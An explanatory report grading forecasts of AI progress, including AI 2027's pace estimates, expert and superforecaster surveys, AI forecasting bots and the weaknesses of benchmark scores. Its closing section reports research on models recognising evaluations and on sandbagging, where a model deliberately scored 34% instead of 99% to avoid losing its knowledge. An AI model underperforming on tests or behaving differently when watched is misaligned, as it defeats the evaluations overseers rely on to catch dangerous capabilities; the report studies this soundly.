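By the summer, the estimate of real-world progress had risen to roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed, depending on the metrics and averaging method (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

Part of the increase reflects real events. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) had already reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that AI agents were improving at coding faster than they had expected. Revenue had risen further above the scenario's figures, and by spring Lifland thought valuations were about on trend, near the $1 trillion the scenario gave for April 2026.

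Part of the rise from 65% to "70% to 90%" may come from new grading rules. AI Futures Project removed the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 compute predictions because they were old. SWE-bench Verified, one of the worst results in February, therefore no longer pulled the average down. The team also left out the Chinese compute budget for lack of data, and began to estimate uplift separately for public models and for those that companies use internally. Dropping expired predictions makes sense for measuring the current speed of progress, but less sense for judging the forecasters, whose misses should stay on the record. In either case, the two figures can't be compared directly. Grading the August data under the February rules would have shown how much of the rise was real.

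Uplift remained far behind the other categories, again partly because of the revised starting value. The biggest miss was public salience, or how prominent AI is in people's minds. The scenario predicted a rise, but the team's chosen survey showed no progress. The team wondered whether it had picked the wrong measure, since AI seemed much more salient than a year earlier. Some readers trusted the survey more than the team's impression. Others asked why the average included public attention, since it does not make models improve faster. A member of the team conceded that perhaps the category should have been left out, which would have raised the pace.

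In the scenario's mid-2026 chapter, the Chinese government also merges the country's AI projects and prioritizes compute. The team found no sign of this, but it did find that Chinese models were about seven months behind the best American ones on the ECI, close to the six months in the scenario.

### From a pace to a date

The fourth step stretches the rest of the story. If the scenario puts an event at time T, the new date is

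new date = 2025.25 + (T − 2025.25) / m

where 2025.25 is the beginning of April 2025. The August calculation takes the start of 2027 as the date when AI automates coding, and a pace of 0.75. The gap of 1.75 years becomes 1.75/0.75 ≈ 2.33 years, which gives 2027.58, or about the start of August 2027. Here is the same event under the other averages.

| Average used | Pace | Automated coding arrives |
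|---|---|---|
| February, categories (low end) | 0.58 | April 2028 |
| February, headline figure | 0.65 | December 2027 |
| February, single predictions (mean) | 0.75 | August 2027 |
| February, single predictions (median) | 0.84 | May 2027 |
| August, low end | 0.70 | October 2027 |
| August, high end | 0.90 | March 2027 |

The February rows use the same data but differ by 11 months. Averaging pace multipliers before converting them to dates also affects the result. For example, if one indicator has a pace of 1 and another has a pace of 0.5, their mean is 0.75, which gives August 2027. Converting them separately gives January 2027 and October 2028, with a midpoint of November 2027. Using the scenario's somewhat stronger "superhuman coder" milestone, which arrives in March 2027 instead of January, also makes the result about three months later.

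The formula assumes that the ratio between real and predicted speed stays constant. A reader of *Checking in on AI-2027* gave a reason to expect this, arguing that a story built from the most likely next step at every stage will run too fast. Suppose a story has ten steps, each with a 50% chance of taking one month, 30% of taking two and 20% of taking five. The most likely time for each step is one month, so the story lasts ten months. The average time is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.1 months, so the real sequence takes 21 months on average. Even a forecaster with perfect probabilities would consistently get a pace of about 0.48. A team member replied that they had partly corrected for this by checking that the whole trajectory felt plausible, so the effect on AI 2027 is probably smaller.

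The ratio may also change, because in February the team expected growth in training compute and research staff to slow. At a constant 65% pace, the scenario's takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence would have fallen between late 2027 and mid-2029. With the slowdown included, the team's model gave a range of mid-2028 to mid-2030.

The team gives the calculation little weight. In August, Kokotajlo moved his forecast for the "Automated Coder" milestone one month earlier because of it. A company reaches that milestone when it leads the field and would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median forecast was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030, though all three had access to the same grades.

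Less than three months later, the constant ratio looked doubtful. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used METR's estimate of Anthropic's rate of progress to infer that AI was speeding up that progress by a factor of 1.7. That would put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario, whereas in February the closely related measure of uplift had the lowest grade of all. A speedup this large had less than a 4% chance under even the most aggressive of the forecasters' August models. The forecasters all now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. The new evidence concerns one company, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

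### Graders with other rules

Measuring lateness in weeks makes the same results sound better. *Checking in on AI-2027* concluded that the predictions for August 2025 came true in September, late by "weeks, not months". But if five months of predicted progress takes six, the pace is 0.83, and at that pace an event predicted for 21 months away would arrive more than four months late. The check also compared a prediction about OSWorld, a test of everyday computer use, with scores on a corrected version of the test. Some models scored higher on the corrected version than on the original, and at least one scored lower.

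An independent tracker sorts 53 predictions from AI 2027 into six statuses. About a year after publication, it listed 14 as confirmed, 3 ahead, 10 on track, 4 behind, 13 emerging and 9 not yet testable. Its maintainer reports that 51% (27 of 53) are on track or better. The share is 61% (27 of 44) without the untestable predictions, and 87% (27 of 31) without the emerging ones as well. The tracker is useful mainly for its separate entries, which show something an average would not show: predictions about security and government tended to come true early, while many about capability ran late. For instance, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown software flaws about a year before a model does so in the scenario. But the maintainer calibrates the statuses partly against the AI 2027 team's own grading, so agreement between the two is weak confirmation.

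Verdicts in words avoid false precision but depend on how the grader reads the claim. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay "Situational Awareness" argued that AGI by 2027 was plausible, and a scorecard two years later graded eight of its predictions: three on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to call. The prediction graded wrong was that open-source models would fade. By mid-2026 they were about three to six months behind the best proprietary models and much cheaper. The grader admits that the prediction holds if it means only that the very best models stay proprietary, but chose the reading a careful person would have taken away in 2024. The scorecard also states in advance that a gap of more than about 18 months for two consecutive model generations would reverse the verdict.

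The State of AI Report, an annual review that ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, has the strictest rule. It never edits the wording afterwards, and it grades each prediction a year later as a hit, a partial or a miss. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, 33 were hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. That is 48% counting only hits and 57% with half credit for partials. The latest batch had two hits, five partials and three misses, which is 20% and 45% by the same two methods.

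Most of the misses were about timing. In 2023 the authors predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within the year. They marked it a miss in 2024, though spending later passed that mark. A pace multiplier would have given the forecast partial credit. The multiplier is more informative for a government deciding whether to prepare at all, because a forecast that is running late calls for a different plan than one that is wrong. The deadline rule is better if a budget or a legal duty depends on the date.

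### Grading one's own work

When the AI 2027 team grades its own scenario, the grades are open to the objection that forecasters will be kind to themselves. The team replies that anyone can check its work, because it published the method, predictions and grades in a spreadsheet. The State of AI Report says much the same about its own verdicts, but advises readers to treat the partial ones with suspicion.

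The February grading does not look self-serving. The team led with the 65% average when it could have used 75% or 84%, and it kept the harsh baseline for uplift. The August changes are less reassuring, because dropping the old benchmark predictions also removed a bad miss. Publishing the data lets critics redo the arithmetic, and the critic who found the faulty graph showed that this can work. Publication helps much less with checking uplift, where the data are the team's own estimates, or the choice of what to grade.

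Fixing the list, the weights and the curves before the results come in is better protection. The team has done some of this for the end of 2026. In February it gave the scenario's values for the leading company as $55 billion in annualised revenue and a valuation of $2.5 trillion. It gave two values for the 80% time horizon, about three working weeks (roughly 120 hours) from the old model and about a year (roughly 2,000 hours) from a trajectory in the new one. The gap is about four doublings, which would take 16 to 18 months at the doubling times that Kokotajlo and colleagues estimated in April. An AI model with a 120-hour horizon would be on pace by the first curve and well over a year behind by the second, so the team should say which curve counts before it sees the score.

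## How accurate numerical forecasts of AI progress have been

One small team wrote AI 2027, so its grades are weak evidence of how well people in general forecast AI. In several surveys, hundreds of people have answered the same numerical questions, and enough of the outcomes are now known to compare the groups that governments tend to consult: AI researchers and other subject experts, company leaders, the general public, and superforecasters, who have an exceptional record in earlier forecasting contests, mostly on geopolitics.

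Nearly all of these groups expected AI test scores to rise more slowly than they did. Their forecasts of AI's effects on the world had a more mixed record.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the results for the 38 questions that have since resolved. The table shows the probability each group gave to outcomes that AI later achieved.

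| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the Olympiad question, these probabilities give Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84, against 0.25 for a blind guess of 50%.

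On short-run questions across all subjects, the superforecasters were about as accurate as the experts, and both groups were far more accurate than a sample of the educated public. Both groups overestimated progress in at least one other technology, hydrogen made with renewable electricity. The superforecasters' median forecast for its cost in 2024 was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. An earlier analysis published by Open Philanthropy also found that forecasters in a prize tournament on the site Metaculus underestimated progress on AI benchmarks but overestimated other measures, such as compute and publications.

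Individual forecasters in the tournament did no better than a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but even the median didn't clearly beat the algorithm. This is partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which simple rules predict well.

### The expert panel and Todd's scoring

The Forecasting Research Institute started a larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The expert groups gave similar forecasts, and the public usually expected slower progress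 than the experts did.

Todd joined the panel in August 2025. In October 2026, he compared the forecasts, including his own, with what had happened. The table combines his scoring with the panel's published medians.

| Question | Who and when | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | Experts, 2025 | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| | Public, 2025 | 50% by 2030 | |
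| | Todd, 2025 | 32% by end of 2026 | |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems) | Experts, late 2025 | 14% in 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| | Todd | 23% by end of 2026 | |
| Longest 80% time horizon by end of 2026 | Experts, spring 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May |
| | Superforecasters, spring 2026 | 3.5 hours | |
| | Public, spring 2026 | 3 hours | |
| | Todd | 6 hours | |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |

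Todd expected faster progress than most of the panel, yet models passed his end-of-2026 forecast for FrontierMath a year early, scoring 40% at the end of 2025. Only 23% of the experts had a median forecast of 90% or more by 2030.

The LiveCodeBench Pro result is less dramatic than it looks because the problem set was small. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025, matching the experts' median forecast for the end of 2030. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Before then, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. Todd's 53% would be eight problems out of 15, if the set was the same size. Both scores are well above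 the experts' 14%, but one lucky solution adds almost seven percentage points.

The time horizon forecasts became outdated even faster. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the survey opened on 20 April 2026, when the longest measured horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. METR published a result of just over three hours while people were still answering. Todd's forecast of six hours, with a range of about five to nine, seemed on track in October.

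Revenue is perhaps the most informative of these misses, because customers have to pay for a product and a company can't raise the figure by training on a test. AI 2027 predicted faster progress overall than has occurred, but its revenue forecast was too low. It had the leading company earning an annualised $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for all the frontier companies by the end of 2026 may be too high.

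### What AI researchers expected in mathematics

The largest miss was in mathematics, where nobody disputes what counts as success. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers with papers at top conferences estimated when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute selected these seven problems in 2000, and people had solved only one of them. Todd reports that the median answer was about 2054.

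In September 2026, AI seems to have solved the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. By October, it had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. If the Navier–Stokes result holds, the researchers' median forecast was about 28 years too late.

The LEAP experts did better in 2025, when their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. A quarter gave less than 30% and another quarter more than 81%. Spread evenly, 60% by 2040 is about 4% a year, so few of them can have expected a solution within a year or so. Todd put the chance of one by the end of 2027 at 7%. He had expected a gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea. This was reasonable,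 and a FrontierMath score alone could not have shown how small the gap would be.

### Forecasts that were too high, and some that held

Some forecasters erred in the other direction. Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people to make forecasts for 2025. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the outcomes.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
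|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 = human expert baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

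This was an unusual group, recruited mainly through the AI Digest's newsletter and social media. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, yet they still underestimated revenue by almost half. They were much closer on benchmarks, though they overestimated the score on SWE-bench Verified. Some had argued for a high score because companies train specifically for this test, others because scores usually climb quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve. Epoch AI considers these arguments broadly right and is slightly puzzled that the score wasn't higher, since the many models it has run have together solved 87% of the problems.

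The same survey shows how well respondents judged their own uncertainty. They could add a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The answer fell within 87% of these ranges for SWE-bench Verified, but only 58% for revenue.

Respondents also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high during 2025, which it did. Many had thought that models couldn't give much help to people without expertise. A similar question about persuasion couldn't be resolved because OpenAI dropped the category, which can happen with any forecast that depends on a company's own classification.

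Todd found that only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and only by a little. His rule of thumb is that what they predicted would happen in six months would take six to 18. AI Forecast Ledger's assessment is much harsher. It marks Amodei's prediction about code as missed, along with Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. Much of the difference arises because the ledger counts late predictions as missed, while Todd allows for delays. Given Anthropic's later count of merged code, Amodei's prediction was late but not absurd. Nobody can measure how late Musk's is without first deciding what "smarter" means.

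Most forecasters also said that AI would have little visible effect on GDP and employment by now, and Todd counts that as correct. This was an easier forecast than the others, since anyone who assumed no change would have made it. Its accuracy is also weak evidence about the next few years. Karger and Kuusela (2026) found that experts disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they hold different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to an economy, and less because they disagree about how soon it will arrive. Better benchmark forecasts would therefore not resolve most of that dispute.

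### Why so many forecasts were too slow

AI progress sped up in 2024, so forecasters in early 2025 had to guess whether the faster rate would last or fall back to the older one. Todd often picked a value halfway between the two trends, but the faster one continued.

The time horizon question shows how much this choice matters. Starting from 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026, there were about 8.4 months left in the year. If the horizon doubles every seven months, the long-run rate, it reaches

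1.5 × 2^(8.4/7) ≈ 3.4 hours

by the end of December. That is almost exactly what the experts and superforecasters predicted. If it doubles every four months, closer to the rate that Kokotajlo and colleagues estimated that April, it reaches about 6.4 hours, near Todd's forecast. The panelists may have reasoned in some other way, but their medians are what the older trend would give.

The second cause is a mistake about percentages. Todd says he didn't fully appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as large an improvement as a rise from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who reads scores on a straight line would expect the same improvement to raise a 10% score to only 12%. Forecasters can avoid this mistake by converting the score p into odds, p/(1 − p), and assuming that the odds grow by a constant factor. For example, if a score rises from 10% to 20% in six months, the odds rise from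 0.11 to 0.25, a factor of 2.25. The two methods then give these predictions:

| Months later | Straight line | Constant growth in odds |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30% | 36% |
| 12 | 40% | 56% |
| 18 | 50% | 74% |
| 24 | 60% | 87% |
| 30 | 70% | 94% |

The odds method also predicts that progress slows as scores near the top of a benchmark, where straight-line extrapolations overshoot. The method's curve is steepest at 50%, and SWE-bench Verified was already past that point, at about 72%, when many people made their forecasts.

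Forecasters also used old data. The AI Digest's survey gave the three companies' revenue as $4.7 billion, based partly on figures for August 2024. The true level by the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew about 4.8 times from the correct baseline, to $30.4 billion. Tripling the correct baseline gives $19.2 billion, so the outdated figure explains only a small part of the miss. LEAP had a similar problem when it asked about the share of working hours in which people use generative AI. It showed panelists a baseline of 2%, but a later version of the same research implied about 4.1%.

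Finally, people seem to update slowly. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. The researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a 2022 survey. Someone who has taken all the current evidence into account shouldn't be able to guess the direction of their next revision, but for several years anyone could have guessed that these dates would move earlier.

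LEAP panelists have since revised their views only slightly. The panel rates a technology's impact on society on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is comparable to electricity. Between the summer of 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average expectation for AI in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. These small revisions aren't necessarily a mistake, because a higher maths score may not be a strong reason to change a forecast of AI's impact on society in 2040.

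Forecasters can also update too far. When OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, the best reported FrontierMath score jumped from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast of the score at the end of 2025 was too low before the announcement and slightly too high afterwards. Epoch AI's reviewer of the survey had thought 75% a reasonable forecast, almost double the actual result.

### How much weight the record can bear

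The resolved AI questions number in the dozens at best, and they aren't independent. A single strong model can raise the best score on five benchmarks in the same week. If n questions all have a correlation of ρ with one another, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent questions. With five questions and a correlation of 0.8, that is 5/4.2, or about 1.2. (The 0.8 is an illustrative number.) The misses on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the time horizon may therefore be closer to one surprise than three, namely that the faster trend continued. Had progress fallen back to the older rate in 2025, the cautious forecasters would probably have looked good on all of them at once.

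The choice of questions also matters, because researchers write them about benchmarks that look hard but not hopeless, where scores are most likely to rise quickly. Todd reviewed his own forecasts, though by his account the earliest weren't formal. Of the five formal forecasts he counts, three fell within his stated range and two predicted much slower progress than occurred. Reporting misses as well as successes is fair, but five is a small number. Some of the benchmarks also changed while people were forecasting them. For example, a July 2025 update to OSWorld altered most of its tasks.

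Forecasts of the biggest milestones can't be checked for accuracy yet because none has resolved. In the spring of 2026, the median LEAP expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and put the date at 2050 if that happens. The panel defines AGI as AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

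In the 2022 tournament, the correlation between participants' accuracy on short-run questions and their estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100 was close to zero, so short-run accuracy didn't show whose long-run views to trust. The superforecasters' poor results on benchmarks are therefore a reason to discount their benchmark forecasts, but only weak evidence against their views on the end of the century.

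### Forecasts made by AI

AI systems now forecast about as well as skilled people, at least on short-run questions. Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed by 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) puts the latest gap at 0.26 points, far too small to show that either team is better. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots did much worse than the best ten.

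In August 2026, AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. The forecaster de Neufville had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but he changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026).

A second comparison is more contested. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the answer, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from people working largely alone, whereas superforecasters do better in teams and when they revise their answers. The institute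 acknowledges that the comparison gets less reliable with time, and planned to collect new human forecasts in the autumn.

Good Judgment also suspects the AI systems of copying market prices. Some ForecastBench questions come with a prediction-market price, which is itself a good forecast, and the answers of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus (2026) ran a broader test and found that no forecaster on the benchmark, including the superforecasters' median, clearly beat the market price after allowing for the number of tests. On those questions, parity may mean only that people and AI systems were equally good at staying close to the market price.

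In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard on which AI models estimate the probability of catastrophes. According to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the dashboard reports the median estimate from the four models with the highest ECI scores, with no more than one from each model family. Each model does its own web research and gives a short rationale. The process runs weekly, according to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026).

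| AI causes a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people | AIRO, September 2026 | LEAP experts, May–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The experts answered a slightly different question, and the four models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

AIRO also produces conditional forecasts. The models forecast a best ECI score of 176 in March 2027. Under the condition that the score instead reached the 75th percentile of each model's own forecast, the estimated risk by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would take 0.47% to about 0.67%. This is close to what Sarma and colleagues ask for, because it links an indicator that officials can watch to the outcome they care about. However, the link consists of the models' judgments, so it couldn't justify a grounded threshold.

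There is also no practical way to check the headline numbers. If no catastrophe happens by 2030, a forecast of 0.47% will get a Brier score of about 0.00002, and one of 5% will get 0.0025. Both scores are excellent, and one non-event isn't enough to tell which forecaster was right. Skill on questions that resolve in weeks is some reason to take the models seriously, but the same reasoning failed for people in the 2022 tournament. Changes in AIRO's estimates are probably more useful than their levels. If its estimate for 2030 triples in a month, someone should read the rationales.

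### How much lead time to allow

Policymakers should be ready for AI capabilities well before the median expert date. In 2025, experts expected models to score 75% on FrontierMath in about five years, but models passed that score in about one. Models reached the score experts had forecast for 2030 on LiveCodeBench Pro within weeks. These are among the worst misses, so they don't establish that everything takes a fifth of the forecast time. But they justify asking whether a plan would still work if the capability came in a quarter of the forecast time.

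Suppose an agency needs 18 months to hire testers and build a laboratory, and the median forecast for the capability it worries about is four years away. If it plans for the median date, it can wait two and a half years before starting. If the capability might arrive in one year, the agency is already six months late. It could start with the cheap tasks that take longest, such as recruitment and security clearances, and delay buying expensive equipment until the indicator changes.

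It helps to compare any survey result with a simple trend line. In the spring of 2026, the median expert gave an even chance that AI would reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2030. The superforecasters' median was 2028 and the public's was 2037. But the best model was already at 3.1 hours, less than one and a half doublings short of eight. Even at the old rate of seven months per doubling, AI would reach eight hours in about February 2027. Experts may have good reasons to expect the trend to break, and a ministry that plans for 2030 ought to know what those reasons are.

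A date from the earlier part of the forecast range is often better for planning than the median. LEAP experts put a 25% probability on AGI by 2039 if it arrives before 2100, and an 80% probability on it arriving before 2100. Together, these give roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, eleven years before the median. Many governments would prepare for a flood that likely. Expert disagreement is another reason to look beyond the median. Murphy and colleagues found that it accounts for about half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts, so a minister who consults one expert may get a date decades away from another expert's.

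This evidence does not support moving every forecast earlier by a fixed amount. Todd says he had corrected his main mistakes by the end of 2025 and was more accurate afterwards, so an adjustment based on older errors might now be too large. The case for a shorter lead time is also much weaker for jobs and growth, where forecasts of little change have held so far. A labour ministry could reasonably keep the median forecast as its main assumption for unemployment, provided its payment systems would be ready if the figures began to change.

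## What a benchmark score says about real capability

Preparing early for a forecast score makes sense only if high scores reflect the ability officials care about. They often do, at least roughly, but scores can rise without a matching gain in ability, and a model can be much better or worse at real work than its scores indicate.

### Tests that run out of hard tasks

The most familiar problem is saturation, which benchmarks tend to reach within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for the model, lists scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (the hardest FrontierMath problems), 99.9% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench. A later model could be far better at attacking software and still only tie GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench.

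Mistakes in a test can also hold scores down. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced a second version of FrontierMath in June. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that Epoch AI had corrected errors in that share of the problems. The ranking of models stayed broadly the same, but scores rose across the board, so some of the models' apparent weakness in mathematics came from errors in the test. If a law had set a threshold based on the old version, the correction alone could have moved an unchanged model past it.

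### Learning the answers and training for the test

Contamination means that a model's training data included the test questions or their answers. Developers train models on huge amounts of web text, and many benchmarks are on the web, so this can happen by accident. The model may then recall an answer it couldn't have worked out. Sarma and colleagues report that contamination has been documented across widely used tests.

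One way to detect whether models have memorised a benchmark is to write a new test of equal difficulty. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) wrote more than 1,000 new problems modelled on the popular GSM8K set. Some families of models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new problems, and models that were better at reproducing the old problems tended to lose more. The leading models of the time showed little difference. SWE-bench Verified is more exposed to memorisation because its bugs come from public software projects, where the original fixes are also available. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it, partly because leading models from several companies could reproduce some of those fixes.

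Developers can raise a score without leaked answers by training a model on thousands of tasks that resemble the test. The model will then improve more at those tasks than at the wider skill. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this by comparing models' scores with those predicted from their overall capability. Several of Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues consider this weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things.

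Small tests are the easiest to tune for. *How to game the METR plot* criticizes people for drawing conclusions about AGI and the US-China AI race from just 14 of METR's tasks. A company that trained on a few similar problems could have shifted METR's trend line, one of the most widely quoted in AI.

### Tests of a different skill

Even an uncontaminated test can have poor construct validity. OSWorld is supposed to measure how well models use a computer, but Epoch AI (2025) found that it relies on simple tasks and that success often depends on interpreting ambiguous instructions. A model could therefore improve its score by getting better at guessing what the test's writers meant.

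Automatic grading creates a similar gap in programming. In 2025 METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from open-source projects. The model's code passed the projects' tests on 38% of them, but none of it was good enough to merge as it stood, because of problems such as missing documentation and poor code quality. METR cites this drop as one reason why a long time horizon doesn't mean that AI can do a programmer's job. (Written tests of biological knowledge raise the same doubt about practical laboratory skill.)

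### Attempts, tools and computing budget

A benchmark score measures a model in a particular setup, and the setup can matter as much as the model. Most current models can use extra computing power to reason before they answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) varied the amount of reasoning on a test of simple questions. On the paper's strictest measure, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8.0% with no reasoning and 44.7% with a lot of it.

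The effect of raising the budget also depends on the subject. Raising the budget of Gemini 4 Carbon, a stronger Google model, from low to high increased its score on maths and symbol tasks from 55.1% to 97.5%, but its score on vision tasks only from 66.8% to 69.9%. An official who saw only the low-budget results would have concluded that the model was better at vision than at maths.

Tools make it even harder to compare models. GPT-6 Astra got its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning between steps. According to MindStudio, a company that sells tools for building with AI, the older models on OpenAI's chart were tested under less favourable conditions. The adapter may fairly reflect how people use the product, but the chart still mixes the effects of a better model and a better setup.

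### Companies that influence their own scores

Companies have strong reasons to influence the tests that investors and governments look at. Two episodes from 2024 and 2025 are the best known.

Epoch AI released the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024 but didn't disclose that OpenAI had paid for it until December, when OpenAI announced its o3 model. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions. It had agreed verbally not to train on them, and Epoch AI was keeping back a set of problems for checking. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role, and Epoch AI later called its lack of transparency a mistake.

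OpenAI had announced a score of about 25% for o3 on FrontierMath. When Epoch AI tested the public version in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. Epoch AI pointed out that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different selection of problems, and the public model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI cheated. But anyone who took 25% as the public model's score was using a figure more than twice as high as Epoch AI's result.

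In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. This version, which Meta had tuned for conversation, came second. The version that the public could download later came 32nd. LMArena said that Meta's reading of its rules didn't match what it expected of companies, and it tightened the rules.

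Funding doesn't have to bias a result. Epoch AI discloses that Google DeepMind paid for the paper behind the ECI and that some of its safety researchers helped write it. But Epoch AI owns the index and publishes the code, so a rival company's staff can check whether the method favours Google.

### Models that recognise a test

Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release.

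Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured the first ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They asked models to tell which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. Given one example of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Models have improved a great deal since then.

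Recognising a test matters if it changes how the model behaves. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, Meinke, Schoen and colleagues (2024) gave models an arithmetic test and documents they could read. In one version, the documents said that a score above 50% would lead the developers to remove the model's mathematical knowledge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then got 34% of the problems right, compared with 99% when the documents gave it a reason to do well. The situation was artificial, but it resembled a policy trigger, where a benchmark score above a threshold leads to a set response. A model that can read about such a rule could in principle keep its score below the threshold.

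### Why the ECI outlives its component tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index deals with saturation by linking tests together. Epoch AI assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark follows the formula

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability (its ECI value), D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

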